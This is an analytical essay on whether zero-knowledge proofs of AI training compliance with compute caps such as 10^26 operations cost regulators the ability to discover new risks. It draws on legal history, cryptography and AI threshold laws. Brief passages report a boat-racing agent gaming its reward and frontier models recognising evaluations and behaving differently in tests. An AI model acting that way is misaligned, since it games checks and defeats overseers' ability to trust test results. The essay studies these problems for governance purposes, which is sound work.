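# Fixed rules and regulatory discovery when AI developers prove compliance without disclosing their work

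## What a compliance proof shows and what it hides

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the secret data behind it. The idea dates from 1985, and since about 2023 researchers have tried to apply it to training AI models. This would let a developer prove to a regulator that a training run obeyed a rule without handing over its code, data or model.

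This would be a form of minimal disclosure, meaning oversight in which the regulator receives only what it needs to check a stated condition. Minimal disclosure protects trade secrets and the privacy of people whose data was used in training. But the regulator learns only the answer to a question written in advance. It may miss a new hazard, an unfamiliar training method, or an efficiency gain that has made the rule obsolete. Discovery means learning something relevant that no existing rule or question covers. How much discovery is lost, and whether a regulator can recover it without giving up confidentiality, depends first on what the proof contains.

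### A cap of 10^26 operations

Take a developer that must show that none of its training runs used more than 10^26 operations. Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts its training text well. The text comes in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that all this takes, and for a standard language model a common approximation is:

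training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. A model with 2 × 10^11 parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 training tokens therefore needs about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, a little under a fifth of the cap. For comparison, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites about 3.8 × 10^25 operations for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The cap is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute at which legal duties begin or a limit applies. Laws have used thresholds of this order of magnitude.

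Suppose also that the developer feeds its model 15 million tokens at a time. The run then has a million steps, each requiring 1.8 × 10^19 operations.

### From records to an accepted proof

The developer first publishes a commitment, a short value that makes any later change to its secret data detectable. One common construction is the Merkle tree. The developer cuts the data into small blocks and applies a hash function, which turns each block into a short string that nobody knows how to produce from a different block. It then hashes these strings in pairs and repeats this with the results until a single string, the root, remains. It publishes the root, which would change if any number in the data changed. The developer can later reveal a single entry and prove it was in the data by also revealing the hashes that link it to the root, only about thirty for a billion entries. Mixing a random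 secret value into the data stops outsiders from testing guesses against the root.

In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the developer publishes one hash before training, covering the training specification (including the model's architecture, numerical precision and batch size), the dataset and the starting parameters. During training, the developer adds a chain of hashes that commit the developer to selected intermediate results at every step.

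Next comes the predicate, a yes-or-no condition exact enough for a machine to check. The legal rule is the requirement in law or treaty that the predicate is meant to express. "No training run shall exceed 10^26 operations" is a legal rule; the predicate is a program. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, give the general form. A circuit C, built from additions and multiplications, takes a public input x and a secret input w, and the prover shows that it has a w for which C(x, w) = y, where y is a public output. In the example, x contains the commitment and the cap, w contains the specification and the training record, and y is "yes". The circuit first checks that w matches the commitment. Then it keeps a running total:

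F(t) = F(t − 1) + f(t), with F(t) ≤ 10^26 at every step t

Here f(t) is the number of operations that the specification implies for step t. After a million steps the total is 1.8 × 10^25, and every comparison has come out true. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a counter of this kind and note that it needs only one addition and one comparison per step. Nearly all the work is in proving that the chips performed the recorded steps.

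To produce the proof, the developer answers random challenges about the computation. A central technique is the sumcheck protocol, which Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. It settles a claim about a very long sum in a series of quick rounds, each of which halves the number of terms still in question, so a sum of a billion terms takes about thirty rounds. The developer must answer each random number it receives with a simple polynomial that fits its earlier replies. If the claimed sum is false, the developer will almost certainly fail to keep its replies consistent. The protocol suits neural networks because most of their arithmetic consists of matrix products, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. For functions that do not reduce to sums, the developer shows that each input and output pair appears in a table fixed beforehand. The regulator need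 not be online, because the developer can derive the challenges by hashing the exchange so far, without being able to steer them. The result is a single file.

The regulator then runs a public program on the file, the commitment and the predicate, and the program accepts or rejects the proof, typically within seconds. Scaramuzza and colleagues treat an accepted proof as evidence that an auditor can use in deciding whether a company complied, a decision that remains a legal judgement.

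### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

Three properties define a zero-knowledge proof. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) illustrates them with a story adapted from the mathematician Ron Aharoni. A man boasts that he can count the needles on a pine tree at a glance. His friend secretly pulls off a handful. The man looks at the tree again and tells her how many she is holding.

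Completeness means that if the statement is true and both sides follow the protocol, the verifier accepts. A man who can count the needles always gets the number right. Soundness means that if the statement is false, the verifier rejects except with a tiny probability, whatever the prover tries. A man who is bluffing has to guess, and if the handful is equally likely to hold any number from 1 to 100, he has a 1 in 100 chance of passing one round and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of passing three.

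Compliance proofs need knowledge soundness, a stronger form of soundness in which an accepted proof shows that the prover has secret data satisfying the predicate. *ZKBoost* (2026), which presents a proof system for training models made of decision trees, defines its security this way. Proving only that such data exists would mean very little, because a commitment is far shorter than the data it fixes and, in principle, a great many different records match it.

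Zero knowledge is the property that needs the most care. In the story, the mathematician hears only the number of needles already in her hand, so she could have written down the entire exchange herself, without a tree or a friend. The formal definition generalises this by requiring a procedure, called a simulator, for every verifier, including one that cheats. The simulator is given only the fact that the statement is true, yet it produces transcripts that the verifier cannot tell from real ones. Anything the mathematician could work out from the real transcript, she could also work out from one she made herself, so the real one gives her no further information. The exchange still convinces her because she knows that her friend answered without seeing her hand.

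Suppose two developers both prove they stayed under 10^26 operations, but one of them has found a training method that gets ten times as much capability from each operation. If the public parts of their statements match, the regulator cannot tell from the proofs which developer has the new method, because a zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. This loss of discovery follows from the definition of zero knowledge, so faster or simpler proofs will not reduce it.

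### What the regulator has to trust

A regulator could instead rely on attestation, a signed statement from a chip or secure processor about what it ran. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews a proposal in which an extra processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure would count a chip's operations and guard against double counting. The regulator would add up the signed totals.

Attestation is fast, as Xia and colleagues note, but it requires trust in the hardware vendor and in how it built the secure processor. Anyone who extracts the signing key can sign false totals. A regulator who accepts a mathematical proof relies on assumptions, such as the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same hash, and on the correctness of a checking program that anyone may inspect and rerun. Both methods allow minimal disclosure, since secure processors, too, can hide the program and its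 inputs, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of the field by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026).

The difference matters most between states. A handful of vendors own the relevant chip designs, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that an international agreement cannot rest on one firm's supply chain. Yet their own scheme also needs hardware. An auditor would attach a device to the network cables between the developer's machines or, in a weaker version, rely on network cards that run signed software. The mathematics shows only that the answer follows from the records, not that the records match what happened in the data centre. Without hardware of this kind, a developer could invent a consistent set of commitments for computations that never took place.

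### What stays visible

A zero-knowledge proof hides only the secret input. The regulator still sees the statement being proved, and a well-chosen statement can be informative. For example, a developer that proves a bound of 2 × 10^25 tells the regulator more than one that proves a bound of 10^26.

Often the regulator also sees the model's architecture. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the auditor knows it from the start. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keep the specification private, though they accept that outsiders could infer the number of layers and the approximate scale. Their design also makes public the length of the training, the sizes of the proofs, the positions that the auditor chose to test, and the verdict. The running total is public too, so the regulator in the example would learn that it is 1.8 × 10^25, not only that it is below the cap. And since the developer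 publishes hashes at every step, an observer can see when the run started, how fast it went and whether it stopped.

Some of this information could lead a regulator to a discovery by accident. For example, a very capable model with a surprisingly low total would suggest that training had become more efficient. But a developer that values secrecy has a strong reason to choose a design that leaks less, so a regulator cannot count on such leaks.

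### Three prerequisites

Bamberger and colleagues set out the conditions that must hold before a zero-knowledge proof can settle a legal question. The first is that the data must be well defined and open to only one interpretation. A log of operations meets this condition once someone has settled questions such as whether steps the developer repeats after a hardware failure count towards the total.

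The parties must also agree beforehand on the assertion to be proved and on what the prover will disclose about the hidden data. To do this, they must turn a legal statement into code and human judgement into design requirements. This is fairly easy for a numerical cap, but a developer could not prove compliance with a ban on "reckless" training until somebody had replaced the word with measurements.

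A compliance proof also requires a guarantee, from outside the cryptography, that the committed data are the real data. If the prover runs the proof on false data, through error or fraud, the result has no bearing on the legal question. Bamberger and colleagues suggest that contracts, third-party auditors or court orders could supply this guarantee.

Even a true record does not prove compliance with the compute cap, because the cap applies to every run and a proof covers only the runs the developer declares. Suppose the developer's chips could have performed 3 × 10^26 operations during the period. A flawless proof about the declared run of 1.8 × 10^25 operations would leave 2.82 × 10^26 unexplained, enough for a second run at almost three times the cap.

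The usual answer is compute accounting. The developer gives a confidential account of all the workloads in its data centres, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes, and proves that none contributed to a forbidden run and that together they add up to the total capacity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes clear that the regulator must know the total from another source, such as a verified count of the chips. Otherwise, the developer could defeat the method by hiding a data centre.

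An incomplete account is sometimes enough. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a developer can show that a large enough share of the chip-hours did not belong to a large run, or that some chips are incapable of joining one. For instance, chips in small groups with slow outside connections cannot exchange data quickly enough to train a large model together. In the example, the developer would have to rule out at least 2 × 10^26 operations in one of these ways before the remainder became too small to hide a violation.

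### How far the technology is from frontier training

Nobody has yet proved a complete training run of a frontier model in zero knowledge. The first practical proofs of training, from 2023, covered logistic regression, a simple statistical model. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Policharla (2024), one of the researchers involved, put the overhead at roughly 4,000 times on a four-gigabyte dataset.

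*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to deep networks with a system called Kaizen, which was tested on an image network with 10 million parameters. Proving one training step took 22 minutes in the first version and about 15 minutes in the later one that Liang and colleagues cite. Checking the proof was already practical for a regulator, taking around a tenth of a second regardless of the number of steps, but producing it was impractical for a developer. At 15 minutes a step, proving the running example's million steps one after another would take about 28 years, and the model in that example is 20,000 times larger than the one Kaizen was tested on.

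Faster hardware shortens each step but doesn't reduce the number of steps. Existing protocols prove every iteration, so the prover's work grows with the length of the run, as Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) observe.

Newer proofs of whole training runs have mostly widened the range of models covered. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) handles recurrent networks, an older design for processing sequences, and *ZKBoost* handles decision trees. The work closest to current language models concerns fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model. It covers only a low-compute variety, in which a small add-on changes while the rest of the model stays fixed. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues report that proving each step takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

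They trace the overhead to several sources, including that proof systems work with exact integers in a finite range, which AI chips handle poorly, and that the prover must account for every intermediate value in the computation. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, those values fill a total of about 2.9 terabytes of memory. The overhead is far worse for full training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote an estimate by Baker and colleagues of around 500,000 times. If that is a multiple of the training compute, a proof about the example run would need about 9 × 10^30 operations, or 90,000 times the cap it was supposed to enforce. Liang and colleagues, writing in October 2026, avoid the problem by proving a property of the finished model instead.

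Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think the obstacle lies in the method and that sampling can remove it. In their scheme, the developer commits to intermediate results throughout the run, and the auditor picks random steps only after the chain of commitments is complete. The developer then recomputes those steps on its own chips and proves that sampled values in them are correct. The researchers estimate that this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training and that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months.

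Sampling weakens the guarantee but still suits a compute cap fairly well. If the auditor tests 1,000 steps, a developer that falsified 1 percent of all steps escapes detection with probability 0.99^1000, or about 4 in 100,000. A developer that falsified a single step out of a million escapes 999 times in 1,000. But to break the cap in a run declared as 1.8 × 10^25 operations, the developer would have to hide more than 8 × 10^25 operations, which could hardly fit in one step. Sampling would be close to useless for enforcing a rule that a single forbidden step would violate.

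The scheme is still a blueprint, with thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the calculation that determines how each parameter should change, in the floating-point arithmetic that chips use. Nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a full language model, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues concede that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol. The scheme also leaves out reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token and which many leading developers now build. For now, compute thresholds depend on developers' self-reporting.

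## How a checkable rule differs from the purpose behind it

Even a perfect proof system would show a regulator only that the predicate was true. How useful that is depends on how well the predicate matches what lawmakers wanted. Lawmakers who cap training runs at 10^26 operations, for example, worry about what a model might do after that much training. They use the number of operations because it is far easier to measure than the danger.

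### Misspecification

A rule is misspecified when its measurable terms fail to serve its purpose. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, takes the term "misspecification" from AI safety research, where engineers often reward a system for something easy to measure instead of what they want. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming it would earn them by racing. The agent scored more by driving in tight circles, though it crashed into other boats, sometimes caught fire and never finished the course.

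The article compares the agent to a law. The law's purpose corresponds to what the engineers wanted, its text to the reward they chose, and its interpretation and enforcement by officials and courts to the agent's behaviour. A law is misspecified when its effects, once it has been interpreted and enforced, fail to achieve its purpose. A badly worded law can therefore still work tolerably well, since a judge may interpret it in light of its purpose.

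In 1991, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer described two ways a rule can miss its purpose. It can be over-inclusive, covering conduct that a perfect rule would leave alone, or under-inclusive, missing conduct that a perfect rule would cover. Another legal philosopher, H.L.A. Hart, gave the example of a ban on vehicles in a park. If the ban is meant to spare visitors diesel fumes, it is over-inclusive because it also keeps out electric cars. If it is meant to stop loud music, it is under-inclusive because people can carry speakers in by hand. A compute cap can likewise stop a harmless large run and allow a dangerous small one.

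A rule can be useful even if it doesn't match its purpose exactly. "Speed Limit 55" forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but drivers can follow it and police can enforce it much more consistently than "drive safely". So the existence of exceptions is a weak objection to a compute cap. The serious worry is that the cap could become a worse match for its purpose over time without anyone finding out.

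Over-inclusive rules tend to get noticed because the people they wrongly cover have good reason to complain. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars, with a definition so broad that it technically covered new cars with automatic collision avoidance. Commentators soon pointed this out, and the legislature repealed the law and wrote a narrower one. An under-inclusive rule can last until an outsider finds the error, since the people it misses have good reason to keep quiet.

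### A music player and an orbiting missile

Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to settle a long dispute over home taping. Consumers could copy music, but the price of digital recording equipment had to include a royalty, and the equipment had to block copies of copies. Congress expected digital audio tape recorders to become common in homes and wrote the definitions with them in mind. The Act applied to devices that could copy a "digital musical recording", a term that excluded recordings on any object that also held computer programs, such as a hard drive.

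Digital tape never caught on, and music moved to computers. Diamond Multimedia sold the Rio, a portable player that took MP3 files from a computer's hard drive. According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary of *Recording Industry Ass'n of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems, Inc.*, the recording industry sued, alleging that the Rio lacked the required copy control. The trial court held that the Act did cover the Rio but refused to block sales because royalties could compensate for any harm, according to Internet Library, a digest of court decisions.

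The case then went to a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit. Judge O'Scannlain (1999), in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, described the question as whether the Rio was a "digital audio recording device" under the Act. The court held that it was not, because it copied only from hard drives. This meant that any manufacturer could escape the Act by passing the music through a computer. The court acknowledged that its reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act", which was less than seven years old, but it declined to stretch the definition.

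In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to place objects carrying nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then built the Fractional Orbital Bombardment System, which put a missile on an orbital path and brought it down on its target before it completed a full circuit of the Earth. The Institute for Law & AI article argues that the system did not break the treaty, because only an object that completes a full circuit counts as being in orbit. The system still let the Soviet Union strike from space while avoiding the American early-warning system. The United States eventually extended its warning system to detect and track such missiles, and in 1979 the Soviet Union agreed to a ban that named fractional orbital missiles.

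In the Rio case, technology developed in a way that the law's wording did not cover, while in the missile case the Soviet Union designed the technology to avoid the rule's wording. Diamond could still have given a sound proof of literal compliance by showing that the Rio copied only from hard drives, and the Soviet Union could have done so by showing that no warhead would complete an orbit.

### Passing the test in a Volkswagen

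American regulators checked whether a new diesel car met the limit on nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, by running it on rollers in a laboratory. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised the test and changed how the car ran during it.

The first evidence of this came from the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired emissions engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars, and Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) drove them with portable measuring equipment on routes representing traffic conditions in major American cities. CAFEE (2019), the university's emissions centre, lists the cars as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, and puts the award for the project at about $69,387. One car also travelled nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington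 State, according to the ICCT's project page, *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*

WVU Today, the university's news service, reported in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road as the standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much. Cars normally pollute more on the road than in the laboratory. But after similar tests of other makers' cars, one of the university's researchers said that a gap of three to four times would be no surprise, which is well below the factor of 35 measured for the first Volkswagen (WVU Today, *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges*, 2017).

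The same researcher noted that the United States had no standard for testing ordinary cars on the road. The measurements that exposed Volkswagen were therefore not a test of compliance with any existing rule. The Environmental Protection Agency had found nothing wrong in its own follow-up tests of cars already in use. CAFEE says that chance played a major role in the discovery.

The Rio and the orbital missile complied with laws that fell short of their purpose. Volkswagen, by contrast, broke an American law against software that defeats emissions controls, yet passed the test that should have caught it. A predicate can fail in both ways, because the legal rule may not achieve its purpose and the predicate may not accurately capture the rule.

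A cryptographic proof that the Jetta met the emissions limit in the laboratory test would have been valid. Committing to a hash of the engine software beforehand would have made little difference, because the same program ran in the laboratory and on the road and contained both behaviours. A proof could have exposed the cheating only if someone had thought to ask whether the program behaved differently when it recognised a test.

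### Rules and standards

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when the content of the law is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act. A standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care, leaves much of that decision to a judge, who later reviews whether someone's conduct was good enough. Rules usually take more work to create because lawmakers have to settle the answer in advance, while standards take more work to use because everyone who plans an activity, and every judge who reviews one, has to work out what the law requires.

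The comparison can be put as a simple inequality. Suppose a rule costs R more to write than a standard and saves s each time someone applies it. If people apply it n times before it needs rewriting, the rule is cheaper when:

n × s > R

If R is $5 million and s is $50,000, the rule pays for itself after 100 applications. Drivers apply a speed limit on millions of journeys, and driving changes slowly, so a rule is the better choice there. Frontier training looks less suited to one. If 20 runs a year were large enough to need checking, a rule with these made-up costs would have to last five years to break even, which is a long time in AI development.

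Another of Kaplow's arguments for rules is that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires. A developer can work out before a run whether it will exceed 10^26 operations, but would find it much harder to predict whether a judge will later call the run reasonable.

Kaplow also treats a law's level of detail as separate from whether it is a rule or a standard. Each extra condition normally makes a rule harder for people to apply, so lawmakers keep rules simple and accept a poorer fit with their purpose. With cryptography, a regulator's computer could check a proof of a very complicated predicate without much trouble, although the proof would cost the developer more to produce. Lawmakers could then add exceptions and set different caps for different kinds of training. I expect this would remove some of the over- and under-inclusiveness that comes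 from keeping rules simple, but it would do much less about developments that nobody foresaw. For example, the Audio Home Recording Act was extremely detailed, and one of its details left the Rio outside its coverage.

Minimal disclosure, however, rules out a standard almost entirely, because a judge cannot decide whether a training run was reasonably safe without learning about the run. Other fields of law mix rules and standards. Tax codes, for instance, often back up detailed rules with a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets a court disregard an arrangement that exists only to save tax. A court could hardly apply something similar to a training run it was not allowed to see. Confidentiality therefore pushes AI law towards rules even where Kaplow's comparison of costs would favour a standard.

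### What a proof adds to ordinary rigidity

The Rio fell outside a rigid definition that did not involve cryptography, so rules can be rigid without a proof system. Bamberger and colleagues describe two ways zero-knowledge proofs make rules more rigid, which they call stickiness and specificity.

Stickiness means the parties must settle their data and decision procedure earlier than the law usually demands, and have trouble changing them later. This prevents tampering, but if the agreed procedure gives an unexpected result, the parties may find it harder to identify the mistake and use their judgement to correct it. Bamberger and colleagues suggest building in alerts and opportunities to reopen what the parties settled. A developer's commitment, however, fixes its records without limiting what a regulator may ask about them later.

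To make a rule checkable, someone must translate it into a sequence of basic operations on data, which settles points that the law had left open. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) explains that lawmakers often leave such points open on purpose, because they may be unable to agree on details, unsure what situations will arise, or willing to let others experiment. Courts then fill the gaps as disputes come up. Software instead applies one interpretation for as long as it is in use, and the programmer who chose it may have little expertise in the policy and no accountability to voters. In the Rio case, two courts read the same definition in opposite ways. Anyone who had turned that definition into a predicate would have had to choose one reading before the dispute was argued.

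Kroll and colleagues proposed using cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to check automated decisions, especially those of governments. An agency would publish commitments to its decision policy, to the data in a particular case and to the outcome. It would prove that the committed policy, applied to the committed data, gives that outcome. The public would learn that the agency had followed a policy fixed beforehand, without seeing the policy or anyone's private data. If someone challenged the decision, a court could still order the agency to reveal everything. The researchers note that proving software matches its specification does not establish that the specification is lawful, detailed enough or good policy. They advise computer scientists to build systems that people can review afterwards.

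This omission matters more for an AI developer's compliance proof if no review follows. With an ordinary rule, an official who goes through a training log to add up the operations also sees what they were for. If the total is low because the developer has moved most of the work into a stage that the rule doesn't count, the official may notice that the developer has met the rule's wording but not its purpose. A proof shows only that the developer has met the wording. A statement of purpose in the law, which the Institute for Law & AI article recommends, can help a judge interpret the text but has no effect on a program that checks proofs.

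This advantage of human inspection has limits. An inspector who only repeats the official test learns little more than a proof would show, which is roughly what happened with Volkswagen. Noticing a gap also may not be enough to close it. The judges in the Rio case understood exactly what was wrong and still felt bound by the text. But they explained the problem in a published opinion that Congress could read, whereas an accepted proof contains no such explanation.

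Bamberger and colleagues give an example of a proof making matters worse. American law prohibits lenders from using certain personal characteristics, and one could imagine a system in which lenders prove that they never collected data on race. The proof would show that they obeyed the prohibition, but researchers would lack the data they need to discover whether lenders disadvantage a racial group in some other way, such as by using information that correlates with race.

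### The case for fixed predicates

People who defend fixed rules regard much of their rigidity as a benefit. A developer that knows the exact rule can plan an expensive run, confident that it will pass. The same program checks every developer. An official can't go easy on a favoured company, or search the records of an unpopular one for something else to punish.

Kroll and colleagues connect this with the American principle of due process, under which rules must apply generally and not target particular people. If an agency commits to its policy before it knows whom the policy will affect, it can later show that it did not design the policy to target anyone. Their argument was about restraining the government, whereas in a compliance proof the company holds the secret. But a regulator that publishes its predicate in advance is similarly restrained.

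The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1984 American law, shows the danger of loose wording. It criminalised using a computer "without authorization" or exceeding authorised access. Read literally, this covers hundreds of millions of Americans who share a password with a partner or look at social media at work. Prosecutors charged several people with breaking a website's terms of service before courts narrowed the law. The Ninth Circuit warned that a crime so common and so seldom prosecuted invites arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement.

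Fixed criteria also protect people who have relied on them. Kroll and colleagues discuss *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case in which New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because minority candidates passed at about half the rate of white candidates. The Supreme Court ruled against the city, saying that an employer may consider fairness to all races when designing a test but may not throw out the results once candidates have taken it under announced criteria. The drawback of this protection is that the city's concern arose from the results, and by then it was too late to change the test.

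Specific rules have the advantage of making policy choices public. New York City's medical examiner used a program called FST to analyse DNA evidence. A regulator approved the program without defining what it had approved, so nobody knew whether fixing a bug would require a new approval. According to Bamberger and colleagues, unidentified employees apparently made that decision. Writing a predicate would have made the regulator decide. Similarly, a regulator that writes a predicate for the 10^26 cap has to say whether operations used to generate training data count towards the total, and developers and their critics can object before the rule takes effect.

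I find this a persuasive case for fixed, public predicates, but a much weaker one for minimal disclosure. A regulator could apply the same predicate to records it can read, and the developer would get nearly the same predictability and equal treatment. The law could also allow penalties only for breaking the published rule, while letting inspectors use whatever else they see to improve the next version. Secrecy adds protection against officials who would ignore that restriction, and the value of this protection depends on how much one trusts them.

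### Measures that weaken under pressure

A fixed rule also gives developers a fixed target. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that people who know how they are assessed start working towards the measure and lose sight of what it was tracking. Gasser and colleagues argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026) that AI makes this problem unusually severe. They note that test questions have leaked into training data, as OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4, so a higher score may partly reflect familiarity with the questions. Frontier models can also recognise when they are being evaluated. A model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to design software to cheat emissions tests.

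Gasser and colleagues say that measures inevitably decay under enough pressure. Their evidence is about tests of model behavior, so it applies only partly to a count of operations. A model cannot reduce its training compute by detecting that it is being measured, but its developer can look for ways to get more out of each counted operation or to do more of the work where the rule doesn't count it. I therefore expect a compute cap to decay more slowly than a public benchmark, but still to decay if staying under it becomes burdensome enough.

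They propose overseeing the measures themselves. Independent reviewers would regularly examine whether a measure still tracks its purpose, and a sunset clause would make it lapse unless someone revalidated it. Kroll and colleagues also suggest sunset provisions for government software, though they note doubts about whether these lead to real reconsideration. The Institute for Law & AI article favours periodic review but concedes that agencies often treat it as box-ticking.

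A sunset clause is compatible with zero-knowledge proofs, since an expiry date reveals nothing about a training run. The review is harder to combine with them, because reviewers need more than a list of passes to detect most of the signs that Gasser and colleagues tell them to look for. These signs include scores that suddenly reach the maximum, shrinking differences between the best systems, and test results that diverge from real-world outcomes.

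Suppose ten developers all finish their runs at between 9.8 × 10^25 and 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just under a cap of 10^26. A reviewer who saw these totals would have reason to suspect that the developers were planning their runs around the cap, and might ask what they were doing to stay below it. A regulator that receives only proofs that each run was under the cap cannot distinguish this from a year in which all ten stopped at 2 × 10^25. A design that publishes the totals, like the one by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, would preserve this evidence.

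## How compute thresholds go out of date

A compute threshold can lose its value even if every developer stays far below it. Once new methods produce the same model with a sixth of the operations, a developer can train a model that would previously have broken the 10^26 cap and stay well under it without cheating. Lawmakers partly foresaw this, and most compute thresholds come with a way to change the number.

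### Three thresholds and who can change them

Under the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can demand information from developers, and it must amend the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary. It does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission can also designate individual models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

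California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53, a 2025 law, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and requires its developer to publish a report on it at release. Developers must also report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

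California lawmakers considered giving state officials more power to update the threshold than the final law does. SB 1047, which the Legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, would have required a state agency to revise the bill's definition of a covered model by regulation every year. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer, according to an earlier California Assembly analysis. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature, which must pass a new statute to change the number. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, with more each year after that, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

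The most recent figure is only a proposal. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for federal legislation that would include mandatory risk assessments and outside testing. The cutoff under discussion is 10^25 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. If Congress passed a bill, its terms would determine how officials could later change the cutoff.

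All three figures mark the point where duties begin. The cap in the running example is stricter because it forbids larger runs altogether, but it also does not restrict runs below it.

### What a count of operations leaves out

A developer has at least four ways to make a more capable model without crossing a compute threshold, and the legal definitions treat them differently.

Better algorithms are the hardest change to account for when counting operations. A developer that finds a better architecture or picks more useful training data gets more capability from the same number of operations. The count is still accurate, but it corresponds to a more capable model than it did when lawmakers chose the threshold.

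Both laws count the compute used for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. The EU figure covers everything meant to improve the model before release, and SB 53 expressly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Published estimates often leave reinforcement learning out. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, notes that there is no agreed standard and that most estimates cover only the final run of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text.

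Counting these operations doesn't reveal what the model learned from them. Suppose the developer in the running example follows its pretraining run of 1.8 × 10^25 operations with reinforcement learning that uses a tenth as many. The total is 1.98 × 10^25 whether the extra training made the model slightly more polite or taught it to break into computer networks.

Neither count includes computation at the time of use. Many models now give better answers if they write a long chain of reasoning first. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the example model, with 2 × 10^11 parameters, needs about 4 × 10^11 operations per token. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 4 × 10^14 operations, and one that follows a million tokens of reasoning takes about a thousand times as many. Producing 45 million of these longer answers would take as much computation as pretraining did, without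 adding to the training total.

The last route is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Suppose the example model writes 10^13 tokens of training text for a smaller model with 2 × 10^10 parameters. Training the smaller model takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations, and generating the text takes another 4 × 10^24. The EU count includes the generation of synthetic data, so the total is 5.2 × 10^24, well under the EU threshold of 10^25. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data. If the count also included the operations that trained the larger model, the total would be about 2.3 × 10^25, more than twice the EU threshold. Neither law clearly requires this, and it would be an odd rule in some cases, since a developer might train on text from somebody else's model without knowing how much compute was used to train it.

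Lawmakers could close some of these gaps with better definitions, for instance by adding the larger model's training to the count or setting a separate limit on computation during use. But however they define an operation, a count of operations would not reflect improvements in algorithms.

### How fast the number loses its meaning

Ho and colleagues estimated the speed of algorithmic progress in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They placed models and benchmarks from different years on a single scale of capability and found that training efficiency grows about sixfold a year. If reaching a certain capability takes C(0) operations today, and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years it takes:

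C(t) = C(0) / g^t

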